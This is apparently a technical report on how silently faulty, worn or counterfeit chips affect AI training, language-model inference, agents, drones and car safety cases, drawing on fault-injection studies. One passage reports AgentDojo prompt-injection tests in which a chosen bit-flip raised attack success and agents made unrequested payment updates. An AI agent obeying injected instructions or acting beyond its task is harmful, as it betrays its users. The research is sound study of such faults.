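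The table describes a cluster at one moment, but the chance of a fault grows with time. At ByteDance's rate of 3.3 faulty GPUs per 1,000 GPU-years, a cluster of 128 GPUs would have an expected 0.42 faulty GPUs in a year, and about a 34% chance of at least one. The second-hand V100 cluster at Cambridge had 128 GPUs and ran for about a year, so it would have had about that chance of a GPU corrupting data even if its GPUs had been as reliable as ByteDance's.

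Independence is a doubtful assumption for counterfeit chips, because the military cases showed that the share of bad parts varies greatly between lots. Suppose 1% of all second-hand chips are faulty, but the faulty ones all come from the one lot in ten that is bad. A tenth of the chips in a bad lot are then faulty. A buyer who takes 128 chips from a single lot has about a 10% chance of getting any faulty ones, far below the 72% in the table, but should expect about 13 if the lot is bad. Comparing the results of two chips from a bad lot would also be a less reliable check, since both could be wrong.

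### What the baseline depends on

The companies behind these figures did a great deal to keep them low. A diverted or recycled chip may lose some of that protection.

Every genuine chip, including a diverted one, goes through its maker's factory tests, but these are only the first stage of screening. Meta (2022) describes a typical cycle in which the vendor tests a CPU for a few hours and the company that assembles the server tests it for a couple of days at most. Large operators then add their own tests. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study runs stress tests on each newly installed machine and has it train a small language model, whose output it compares with known correct values. It tests the machine again when a customer returns it.

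A buyer's own screening can greatly reduce the number of faulty chips in service. Alibaba tested its CPUs in three rounds before production, which caught about 90% of all the faulty CPUs it found. Nearly two thirds of the total turned up only in the last round, when engineers reinstalled the system software. Without these tests, about ten times as many faulty CPUs would have been in service (3.61 per 10,000 instead of 0.35).

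The ByteDance data suggest a much smaller effect. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faulty GPUs, so skipping them would have raised the number in service by a third. The two estimates may differ because GPUs differ from CPUs, because the chips were used more harshly, or because ByteDance's more thorough checks during service find cases that Alibaba's periodic tests would miss. For a new diverted chip that nobody screens after the factory, a reasonable guess is that missing tests raise the rate to 1.3 to 10 times the baseline. This range does not come from measurements of diverted chips, and a buyer who runs the same tests as Alibaba would avoid most of the increase.

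Regular testing in service also depends on the operator. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, partly while updating firmware or repairing machines. A large company with smuggled GPUs could do the same, but a small one that rents out a few servers probably would not. The small company also could not count on engineers to resolve new failure modes, as they did at Meta to make AMD's accelerators more reliable.

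Alibaba found hundreds of faulty CPUs, kept 27 for study and returned the rest to the manufacturer. Owners of restricted chips cannot return faulty ones, so these chips tend to stay in circulation.

A recycled chip differs from a new diverted one because its first owner may have screened it well. If it ran for a year without trouble, it has passed the early period in which half of ByteDance's cases appeared, but it may be approaching the age at which another 40% appeared. Its error rate could be below or above the baseline.

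Even an honest seller's test may miss a faulty chip. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that the vendor's diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, and it then passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault. A dealer who powered up such a GPU for inspection could have sold it as fully working.

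## Experiments on training AI models with faulty chips

Most models trained on silently faulty hardware perform about as well as those trained on sound hardware. A minority perform much worse, and the usual measure of training progress does not always reveal this. The evidence comes from training on faulty machines and from simulating errors during training on sound ones. None of these experiments used recycled or remarked chips.

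### How an error reaches the weights

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets every word draw on the words before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next word in some sample text, and the software calculates the loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. In the backward pass, the software calculates gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An optimiser then changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. When GPUs work in parallel on different texts, they average their gradients before the weights change.

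An error in any of these calculations can end up in the weights, and the next step starts from those weights, so the damage can outlast the error. Later steps with correct gradients may pull the model back. Gradient clipping, which developers commonly use, can also limit the damage by shrinking the whole gradient when its norm (overall size) exceeds a limit.

### Fifteen machines withdrawn from service

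Ma and colleagues obtained 15 cloud machines that had failed a provider's tests because of silent errors. They paired each with a sound machine and trained the same model on both at the same time, with the same data and settings. Even sound machines can normally give slightly different results, because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the researchers used a compiler that fixes this order. They confirmed that all their sound machines then gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

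One wrong number soon alters everything that depends on it, so a comparison of the final results would not show how many errors the hardware itself had made. The researchers dealt with this by resetting the faulty machine in one of two ways:

- Computation synchronisation: after every attention or feed-forward calculation, the software compares the two machines' results and overwrites the faulty machine's with the correct ones. Each difference must then come from that one calculation.
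- Parameter synchronisation: the software lets errors build up within a training step, then copies the sound machine's weights to the faulty one. This shows how wrong the gradients of a single step are.

With the first method, the researchers trained a 16-layer model for 4,500 steps and recorded the mismatch frequency, which is the share of output values that differed from the correct ones, and the mismatch severity, which is the average size of the differences relative to the correct values. Three machines made no errors in this test. On the worst, Node 11, 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong, while on Node 15 the only errors affected fewer than one value in 100 trillion. At their worst, Node 10's wrong attention values were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value.

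The errors also came in bursts. Node 7 computed correctly for most of the run, with occasional spikes of wrong values. Nodes 10 and 11 made many errors in the first few steps, probably because starting a training run puts an unusually heavy load on the machine.

With the second method, the researchers trained a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps. The largest gradient error, again on Node 11, was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradients. On 12 of the 15 machines, the error stayed below 2%. A few very wrong values evidently make little difference to a gradient with billions of components, at least while the values stay finite.

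The researchers then let the errors accumulate without correcting them. The training loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on its sound partner, but the weights drifted steadily apart. Node 13 matched its partner exactly until about step 450, then diverged quickly. The weights drifted about as fast on machines that made few errors as on machines that made many. A single error seems to be enough to make the weights slightly different, after which even correct calculations widen the difference.

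Drifting weights alone do not mean that a model is worse, because two sound machines that process the same training text in different orders would also produce different weights. To test quality directly, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, meaning they trained the finished model further, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Across the 15 machines, this produced 90 fine-tuned models. For comparison, they also shuffled the data differently on a sound machine.

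In most cases, models trained on the faulty machines were about as accurate as the model trained on the sound machine. The models from nodes 2 and 12 gave the same answers as that model to every question. Where answers differed, they usually differed less than after reshuffling the data. On one set of science questions, however, several faulty machines changed more answers than reshuffling did, up to 21.5% compared with 14.6%.

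Two of the 90 models scored zero. Both came from Node 6, on question sets where the fault-free machine's models scored 90.8% and 87.5%. In the first case, the loss jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover. On Nodes 4 and 7, similar jumps came earlier, and the final models were normal. Node 6 also produced normal models for the other four tasks, so the outcome depended partly on when an error occurred. Testing would immediately reveal a model with zero accuracy, but a jump that left the model a few points worse would be harder to recognise.

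Some machines in these experiments were healthy at first and failed the provider's tests only after use. They are the closest match to a worn chip, but Ma and colleagues do not say how many there were or report their errors separately. All 15 machines in the sample had failed a test that the provider ran, so the experiments do not cover faulty machines that pass such tests, which may behave differently.

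The measurements probably understate the errors. Comparing results after every calculation slows the accelerators down, which can hide faults that appear only under heavy load. Node 14 made errors very rarely when the software compared every calculation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the software compared only once per step.

### 7,664 runs with simulated faults

Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose where or when they fail. Tyagi and colleagues avoided these problems by simulating faults using the design files of the Nvidia H100. Simulating a whole training run in such detail would take far too long, so they replayed short stretches of real training calculations through a simulation of the chip's main parts. In each simulation they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 and recorded the resulting error signature, meaning which values were wrong, by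 how much and in what pattern.

The researchers collected more than 6,000 signatures, the patterns of errors that hardware faults produce, and kept only those that the chip's own error detection had missed. A fault in a tensor core, for example, corrupted the same bit in 3-by-3 patches of a matrix. A fault in a multiply-and-add unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very wrong one, and a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row.

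They then inserted these patterns into real training runs on 16 sound H100s, using versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Across 7,664 complete runs, they varied the type of error, the point at which the fault began and the number format. In each run, the simulated fault stayed on one GPU until the end, as a physical defect would. The affected layer and part of the calculation changed from step to step, because a defective circuit handles whatever work the software sends it.

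The most important setting is the error rate *r*, the probability that the defect visibly corrupts the calculation in a given step. At *r* = 1 the defect corrupts every step, like a point in the circuit permanently stuck at 0. At *r* = 0.001 it corrupts about one step in a thousand, like a circuit that is slightly too slow for a few combinations of data.

Because *r* refers to whole steps, a chip can have a high *r* even though its individual calculations are almost always right. If each operation on the defective circuit goes wrong with probability *e*, and the circuit carries out *n* operations per step, then

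*r* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made an error about once in a hundred million repetitions of the same calculation. At that rate, *r*, the chance of at least one error in a training step, would be about 0.1 with 10 million operations per step and almost 1 with a billion. These operation counts are illustrative, and errors would be less frequent with ordinary training data, because the engineers tested a calculation that they already knew could fail.

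The runs that went wrong did so in four ways:

- Spike and recover: the fault occasionally produces an invalid value, which computers store as "not a number" (NaN). The training software skips the affected step, the loss jumps briefly, and training returns to its normal course.
- Spike and degrade: invalid values become so frequent that the software skips many steps. The model stops learning and its loss climbs.
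- Silent degradation: the errors stay finite, so nothing triggers an alarm. The run finishes normally, but the loss settles at a higher level than it should.
- Gradual drift: small, repeated errors, mainly in the backward pass, push the weights steadily away from their correct values while the loss looks normal.

An experiment that flips one bit once would produce only the first of these, because the other three require a recurring fault. It could therefore miss problems in worn chips, whose faults recur.

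The researchers judged the finished models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 28.5 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between 28.5 equally likely ones. Runs without faults reached 28.54 and varied by up to 1%. Between 57% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the model and number format, finished within that 1%.

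This range depends on the mix of error rates that the researchers chose to simulate, so it is not the chance that a real training run survives a faulty chip. They expect most real defects to cause errors rarely. The results for each rate are more informative. At rates from 0.001 to 0.01, perplexity was indistinguishable from normal in all three formats, and it began to worsen at 0.05. The weights were affected at lower rates than perplexity was. Runs with a rate of up to 0.005 stayed close to the correct weights, but from 0.01 the gap kept growing.

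Some runs also ended much worse than the average. At *r* = 1 in the FP16 format, the median perplexity was 28.58, practically the same as without a fault, but the 95th percentile was 192.4. The fault struck at every step in all of these runs, yet about one in twenty ended with a model nearly seven times as unsure of the next word as the median. The damage evidently depended a great deal on what the fault hit and when. Faults that began at step 2,571 produced a wider range of outcomes than those that began at steps 5,142 or 7,713, when the model had settled.

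The researchers gave some of the larger models two language tests, one on missing words in children's books and one on what a pronoun refers to. Models from the "spike and recover" and "gradual drift" groups scored lower than models from sound runs, despite having near-normal perplexity. Some of the difference could be chance, since Ma and colleagues found that reshuffling the training data alone changed accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points.

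### Three number formats

The effect of a fault also depends on how the GPU stores its numbers. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 spends 5 of them on the exponent and 10 on the mantissa, while BF16 spends 8 and 7. BF16 can therefore hold much larger and smaller numbers, but less precisely. FP8 has only 8 bits in total. For the smaller GPT-2 model, the outcomes were:

| Format | Quality unchanged | Quality changed by more than 1% | Run crashed |
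|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the runs that survived had almost normal perplexity, but it also had the largest share of crashed runs. For an owner of suspect chips, a crash is better than a bad model because it is visible, so FP8 leads to lost time instead of bad models.

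The proposed explanation for the FP8 pattern is the format's narrow range. An error either stays small or exceeds the largest number the format can hold, which leads to invalid values. Range does not explain why BF16 runs crash more often than FP16 runs, because BF16 has the wider range. The size of the errors may be a better explanation. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, a number becomes 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as large in FP16, but 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) times as large in BF16. The next multiplication can easily turn such a number into infinity.

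### Which errors do lasting damage

Corrupting one chosen bit in one chosen type of calculation is a more precise way to find a model's weak points. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) did this on a single GPU with models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Their software flipped a bit in the input of a matrix-multiplication instruction just before the GPU ran it and restored the original value afterwards, so that only the calculation was wrong.

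In the smallest model, over 1,000 steps, only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. The position of the faulty circuit on the GPU made no difference. Faults in the forward pass caused brief spikes at most, while faults in the backward pass could do serious harm. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

How often faults occurred mattered most. Without faults, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. With the worst kind of fault, the loss was still 4.30 when faults struck once every 1,000 steps, but it rose to 4.33 with a fault every 100 steps, 4.77 with one every 10 steps and 7.38 with one at every step. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Repeating the affected step removed the damage. The researchers present these rates as stress tests, well above what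 operators of large clusters report.

They also found a flaw in gradient clipping, which multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the gradient's norm. If an error makes the norm infinite, the multiplier is zero and the whole gradient is lost. On a cluster that averages gradients across thousands of GPUs, one infinite value could therefore erase every GPU's contribution to that step. The optimiser would still change the weights, using only its running average of earlier gradients. Training without clipping was worse, because an extreme gradient made one of the optimiser's running averages infinite and training stopped permanently.

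Altenbernd and colleagues' results for the forward pass seem to contradict those of Tyagi and colleagues, who found that errors in its outputs were among the most harmful and that errors in the weight gradients did little damage. Part of the disagreement comes from the number of GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues trained on 16, so averaging reduced an error in one GPU's weight gradients to a sixteenth of its size, while Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU and had no such averaging. For the forward pass, the hardware-based signatures may corrupt more values at once than a single flipped bit does. Both studies found that errors in the gradients passed back from layer to layer are harmful.

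Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *TrainSDC*, that the size of a spike in the loss is a poor predictor of lasting damage. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in one worker's calculations, in 1% of training steps, and recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end. Errors in the feed-forward part caused the biggest spikes, but these faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that decide which earlier words the model attends to, caused only small spikes but left the largest lasting change. Attention converts queries and keys into shares that add up to 1, so a badly wrong key produces a share that looks normal but goes to the wrong word.

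The lasting change was noticeable mainly because the final losses of repeated fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005, so even a small change could be clear. In a further test with two models of about a billion weights or fewer, 813 fault events over 814 steps raised the final loss by only about 0.02 when each event corrupted ten values, but training collapsed when each event corrupted 100,000 values.

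All these injected errors may be more severe than real ones. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each corrupted value, which in BF16 hits at least one exponent bit 96% of the time. In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, exponent bits flipped least often, and only 1.01% of 600 million corrupted values were infinite or NaN. An alarm that reacts only to such values would miss most errors when they first occur, although later calculations can turn a finite error into an infinite or NaN value.

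The simulation also showed that the damage depends on which part of the chip is faulty. It modeled a version of the GPU reduced to two of its processing blocks and took more than three million hours of simulator time. A fault in the logic that schedules work often corrupted 20% to 75% of one block's output, while a fault in an arithmetic unit corrupted far fewer values. Wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals because the same faulty circuit handles, for example, every eighth or sixteenth number. Neither Altenbernd and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested results wrongly set to zero, which made up about half of the wrong values in the simulation.

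### Real and simulated faults compared

The two kinds of experiment have the same main results. The loss can look normal while the weights move away from their correct values. Most models are usable after training but a few are ruined, and an error does more harm at some moments than at others. The bursts on Node 7 and the recoveries on Nodes 4 and 7 resemble "spike and recover", and the unsynchronised pre-training runs resemble "gradual drift".

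According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, a single machine with silent arithmetic errors pushed the gradient norm of a whole production run to about a million. Engineers isolated the machine, and training continued after a short correction period. Altenbernd and colleagues also saw gradient spikes of that size when they corrupted the backward pass in their experiments.

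The experiments differ most in how often training breaks down. Between 17% and 42% of the simulated runs of the smaller GPT-2 model crashed, while none of the 15 real machines caused even a loss spike in pre-training. One likely reason is that the real machines trained for only 2,500 steps, and the first simulated fault in the GPT-2 runs began at step 2,571. Run length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the early steps are the most sensitive and the real machines were faulty from the beginning.

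Simulated faults are also more regular than real ones. In the GPT-2 runs, software decided at random at each step whether to inject the fault. According to Zheng and colleagues, GPUs that pass general stress tests often fail on specific training data. A real fault can therefore cause no errors for days and then cause many when the workload changes. Clustered errors are probably worse than scattered ones at the same average rate. Altenbernd and colleagues found that a fault lasting nine consecutive steps raised the final loss from 4.30 to 4.35, while a fault lasting one step had no measurable effect.

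The simulated error rate also doesn't cover the full range of severity. Even at *r* = 1, each simulated fault corrupts only one small block of values. Node 11 got nearly 3% of its forward attention outputs wrong, so a badly defective machine can corrupt far more values per step than the simulation assumes. But the model trained on Node 11 had a normal loss, which shows that the effect of errors depends heavily on their type, not just their number.

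All the experiments used models far smaller than the largest in use today, and the evidence on how model size changes the effect of faults is mixed. In the GPT-2 experiments in FP16, quality changed in 13.8% of runs with the larger model and 11.0% of runs with the smaller one. On real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports that NaN values occurred when training larger models. But in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, faults raised the loss by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.08 in the largest. A model with hundreds of billions of weights also trains for much longer on thousands more GPUs, and none of these results shows whether small errors cancel out or accumulate over such a run.

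### Clusters with several faulty chips

Tyagi and colleagues assume that no more than one GPU is faulty at a time, because several at once are relatively rare at realistic fault rates. That is reasonable for 16 sound-looking GPUs, but less so for a large cluster or one built from worn chips. If each of *N* chips is faulty with probability *p*, and faults are independent, the chance of at least two faulty chips is

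1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ − *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹.

| Share of chips that are silently faulty | 16 chips | 128 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Meta's figure) | 0.01% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 (an assumed tenfold rate) | 1.1% | 37% | over 99.9% |

At Meta's rate, the single-fault assumption holds for a cluster of 128 chips. At ten times that rate, it fails for more than a third of clusters, and about half of the clusters with any faulty chip have more than one. Bad lots would again concentrate the faulty chips in fewer clusters.

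Several faulty GPUs could harm training together even if each would be harmless alone, because more training steps would contain an error. A single faulty GPU with an error rate of 0.01 left perplexity unharmed, while quality began to suffer at a rate of 0.05 in the GPT-2 runs. If ten GPUs each had an error rate of 0.01, at least one would make an error in 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of steps. However, ten faults spread over ten GPUs may not do the same damage as one frequent fault.

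The second protection is averaging gradients across machines. If one of 16 machines has a gradient error of 5.1%, like Node 11 at its worst, the average gradient is off by only about 0.3%. With four such machines, the error is about 0.6% if their errors are unrelated and partly cancel, and 1.3% if they all point in the same direction. Chips of the same model with the same worn circuit might make related errors, for instance by getting the same low-order bits wrong. Averaging gives no protection against infinite values, because a single one makes the average infinite.

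The experiment on the 15 real machines comes closest to testing a cluster in which every machine is bad, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine. The loss still looked normal after 2,500 steps of pre-training. But a faulty machine may contain just one bad accelerator, and the researchers did not vary the number of bad ones. A direct test would run the same training job with one, four and sixteen known faulty GPUs, for long enough that their error rates could change. ByteDance's engineers found that a defective GPU's error rate typically rises over time, but the GPT-2 simulations kept the rate constant throughout each run.

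## Experiments on faulty chips in deployed models, vehicles and drones

A single hardware error usually does little harm to a finished AI model, a drone or a driving system. In a minority of cases it leads to a wrong answer that looks normal, or to a crash. Almost all the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately flip bits, usually once per answer or flight. A worn or defective chip would repeat its errors, so these experiments probably understate the harm it could do.

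### How deployment differs from training

A training run has several protections that a deployed system lacks. Gradients from thousands of GPUs dilute one GPU's error, engineers can monitor the loss, and later steps can undo earlier damage. Cloud providers can also test a machine on computations with known results, as the provider in the study by Ma and colleagues did. A drone or a car may have a single accelerator, and it acts on the output within a fraction of a second, with no known correct result for the current scene to check against.

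Deployment is safer than training in one respect, because a wrong calculation usually spoils one answer and leaves the weights intact. An error in the stored weights lasts longer, because every later calculation uses them until the software reloads the model. Error-correcting memory prevents most such errors, but Chen, Tan and colleagues warn in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that outdated hardware often lacks this protection and also suffers from ageing.

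### Language models answering queries

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults into language models, most of which had 7 or 8 billion weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved school mathematics problems, and translated and summarised text. To imitate a calculation error, the researchers flipped one or two bits in a value that a layer had just computed. To imitate a memory error, they flipped two bits in one stored weight, because error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit. Each query got one error, and the software restored any altered weight before the next query.

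Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case, which was Qwen2.5-7B solving mathematics problems with a memory error. Memory errors did more harm than calculation errors because a corrupted weight affects every word the model processes. A single wrong calculation affects fewer values, and the model's normalisation layers, which rescale numbers between calculations, can remove much of its effect.

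Most of the wrong answers to the mathematics problems were fluent. In one, a plus sign became a minus in the second step, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Memory errors garbled up to about 13% of the outputs, which a user would notice, while calculation errors garbled about 1% at most. In theory, worn chips should make mostly calculation errors, so their mistakes should usually be hard to notice.

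A faulty GPU can do far more harm to someone who relies on it alone than to the average user of a large service. Suppose that one GPU in a thousand is faulty, as in Meta's figure, and that each faulty GPU makes one error in every answer, which turns 2.28% of its right answers wrong. A service that spreads queries evenly over all its GPUs would then lose about one right answer in 44,000, while a device whose only GPU is faulty would lose about one in 44. These figures are rough because some of the tests score the quality of a text instead of marking it right or wrong.

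The harm an error does also depends on when it occurs. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits at chosen moments in three models across 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. In multiple-choice tests, a calculation error did the most harm while the model was producing its first word, which usually settles the answer. Later errors had almost no effect. The last three or four of roughly 30 layers were the most sensitive, because few layers remained to smooth out the error.

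One of Sun and colleagues' programming tests comes closest to showing the effect of a lasting fault. The models solved 42.4% of the problems when no errors occurred, 40.2% when a calculation error occurred while they processed the question, and 38.2% when a memory error occurred at the same point. The calculation error lasted for one pass through the model, while the memory error corrupted a weight that stayed wrong for the rest of the answer. A worn multiplier could do more damage than either, because it can make new errors in every pass. Tyagi and colleagues point out that Sun and colleagues' experiments also cover only transient faults.

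Small devices often run quantised models, whose weights are rounded to 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save memory. In tests by Sun and colleagues, these models kept nearly all of their accuracy after memory errors. Integers have no exponent bits, so a flipped bit changes a small integer only modestly. The researchers did not test calculation errors in quantised models, so the result is much less reassuring about a device's arithmetic than about its memory.

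### Agents and safety behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the error in place for a whole task, which is more like a lasting defect than a momentary one. They compared more than 4,300 of these runs with more than 2,400 runs without the error.

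On AgentDojo, a security test for agents that use tools, the three models recovered from 3% to 26% of malformed tool calls, for example by checking the result and making a corrected call. They never recovered after repeating one token (a word or part of a word) until they reached their length limit. Other errors produced valid commands with the wrong content, such as a misread number or a payment update that nobody had asked for.

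The study also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Random errors changed the success rate of these attacks by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to do harm, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% for IBM's Granite. The researchers acknowledge that separating such changes from a model's normal variation would take more rigorous statistics.

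A single error can do much more harm than the average one. Rubey and colleagues repeated all the AgentDojo tests with one error that had already let an attack through. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the tests built around the workplace chat program Slack. The agent completed its ordinary tasks as well as before, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect the hardware. Because the researchers picked this error for its bad effect, the result shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

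These experiments did not test whether errors make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and no public study of random hardware faults appears to have done so.

### Drones and cars

Autonomous vehicles usually divide their computing into perception (working out what is around the vehicle), planning (choosing a path) and control (turning the path into commands for motors or steering). In *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2023) measured how errors in each stage affect a drone. They ran real navigation software while a simulator supplied the scenery and physics. They made 100 flights without errors and 100 for each software component, in which they flipped one bit, once per flight, in a processor register that the component was using.

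Tested in isolation, the perception component that builds a three-dimensional map of obstacles gave wrong results most often. Its errors had little effect on complete flights, because the cells around a wrong one in the map were still correct. Errors in planning and control mattered most, because a wrong speed or heading goes almost directly to the motors. These errors made flights up to 57.3% longer and lowered the share of successful flights by up to 8%. Longer flights also drain the battery, because the rotors use about 95% of the energy.

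With 100 flights per component, the researchers estimated their margin of error at 4.45%, so the 8% drop is probably real, but smaller differences between components could be due to chance. Flipping five bits instead of one in the planner's output lengthened flights by 6.2 seconds and cut the success rate by another 3%. The researchers did not simulate the recurring errors that a worn chip would produce throughout a flight.

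In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report the same order of sensitivity for cars. Bit flips in control reduced the success rate most, followed by planning and then perception. The driving software ran on Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for robots and vehicles, which exchanged data with a driving simulator. *FaultGene* is mainly about a language model that writes test scenarios, and the researchers trained it on earlier results from the same platform. Its tests therefore only weakly confirm those results, but the drone study independently supports the same order.

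Experiments on the same platform also suggest that a chip could be dangerous merely because it is slow. When the system lost 1% of its camera frames, the car overtook another vehicle successfully in 97% of runs. When it lost 10%, the car succeeded in only 55%. Success at following another car fell less, from 99.6% to 94.2%. Frames that arrived too late counted as lost, so a remarked module that is slower than its label claims could cause the same problem even if it made no arithmetic errors.

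Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested random errors in the neural network of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. In simulated drives, flipping two randomly chosen sign bits in the weights caused no accidents. The car followed the vehicle ahead too closely in 0.5% of runs, and left its lane in 1%, the same share as without errors. If this test had 400 runs, like the paper's main experiment, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The test did not cover exponent bits.

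Single errors can have much larger effects on object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and people in an image. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in three detectors. In the worst cases, one flip created more than 100 false objects or erased about 90% of the correct detections in an image. They also held one bit at 1 through 126 frames of a driving sequence to imitate a permanent fault. False objects then persisted from frame to frame and covered up to 83% of the image, and the detector kept missing up to 64% of the objects it had previously found.

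These extremes come from older detectors. Flips in the mantissa, which makes up 23 of the 32 bits in the number format the researchers used, had no relevant effect, so most randomly placed flips would be harmless.

The perception results conflict less than they seem to. Hsiao and colleagues injected one brief error into a map with plenty of redundant information, whereas a stuck bit gives the planner wrong information in every frame. Perception may therefore be the stage least sensitive to cosmic-ray errors, but not necessarily the stage least sensitive to a defective chip.

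### What an unknown part does to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the argument for a car's electronics concerns random hardware faults, which engineers count in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. If a part has dangerous faults at a rate λ and the system's checks catch a share *c* of them in time, the rate that remains is

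λ × (1 − *c*).

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for cars. The limit that engineers usually quote for its strictest class, ASIL D, is 10 FIT for a whole function such as steering, so one chip may use up only part of it. Suppose that a chip with a known history has 100 FIT and that the checks catch 99% of its faults. An unknown chip might be worse in either respect or both:

| Chip | Dangerous faults (FIT) | Share caught | Faults left (FIT) |
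|---|---|---|---|
| Known chip | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Unknown chip, same checks work | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Unknown chip, checks work less well | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Unknown chip, worse in both respects | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The fault rates and shares are assumptions, but they show how two moderate problems multiply. Either problem alone raises the fault rate to the limit, and both together raise it to ten times the limit. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year, 1 FIT means one dangerous fault every 20 years, and 100 FIT means five a year.

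Both numbers in the formula depend on evidence that is missing for an unknown chip. The maker estimates the fault rate for new parts at stated temperatures and voltages, so that estimate doesn't apply to a recycled chip with an unknown past or a commercial chip remarked as military grade. Engineers design the checks around the ways the genuine part tends to fail, so the checks may miss faults caused by a solder joint cracked during careless removal or by different silicon under a false label.

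A new, genuine chip that has been diverted should have the same physical fault rate as one from the authorised channel. But the safety case for a car that uses it is weaker, because the chip's manufacturer may refuse to supply the supporting data. The car could be as safe as one with an authorised chip without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

ByteDance found 13 silently faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 370 FIT. Even ordinary data-centre GPUs like these would need checks that catch more than 97% of such faults to meet a limit of 10 FIT. The comparison is loose because an embedded module is smaller and works under different conditions, and because many silent errors would never endanger a car.

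Hsiao and colleagues noted in 2023 that no comprehensive standard existed for autonomous drones, so a drone maker may have no fixed limit that an unknown chip would exceed.

### Target recognition on an embedded module

An attack drone might carry an embedded module that runs an object detector and sends a target's location to the guidance software. Smuggled Nvidia chips reach Russia, and a weapons maker there could not ask Nvidia for reliability data. The studies of civilian detectors suggest three ways a silently faulty module could spoil an attack.

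In a crash, the software stops or restarts. The drone loses its guidance for a time and may keep flying without it or fall. It does not pick a wrong target, and an engineer who recovers it has an obvious symptom to investigate. Some arithmetic errors also count as crashes because they produce invalid values that the software can detect and treat as a failure.

In a missed detection, the software keeps running but the target disappears from its output. An attack drone with this error flies past its target and is lost, and the same error in a ship's missile defense system could lead to the loss of the ship. Operators would struggle to identify the cause in either case, because camouflage, bad light and a poorly trained model also lead to missed targets.

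A confident false detection is the most dangerous of the three for bystanders, because the module reports a target where there is none, perhaps at a house or a civilian vehicle. Detectors attach a confidence score to each object, and the guidance software treats a false target with a high score as real. A person watching the video can reject the false target, but not if the drone completes its attack without a radio link.

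Tracking software removes many false detections by requiring an object to appear in several frames. Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second, one-off errors put a ghost in the same place in 1% of frames, and the tracker accepts an object after five frames in a row. The chance that any given run of five frames all contain the ghost is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or roughly one false target in 278,000 hours of flight. A defective circuit that creates the ghost in every frame passes the tracker after half a second. The assumption that errors are independent makes trackers work, and a permanent fault violates it.

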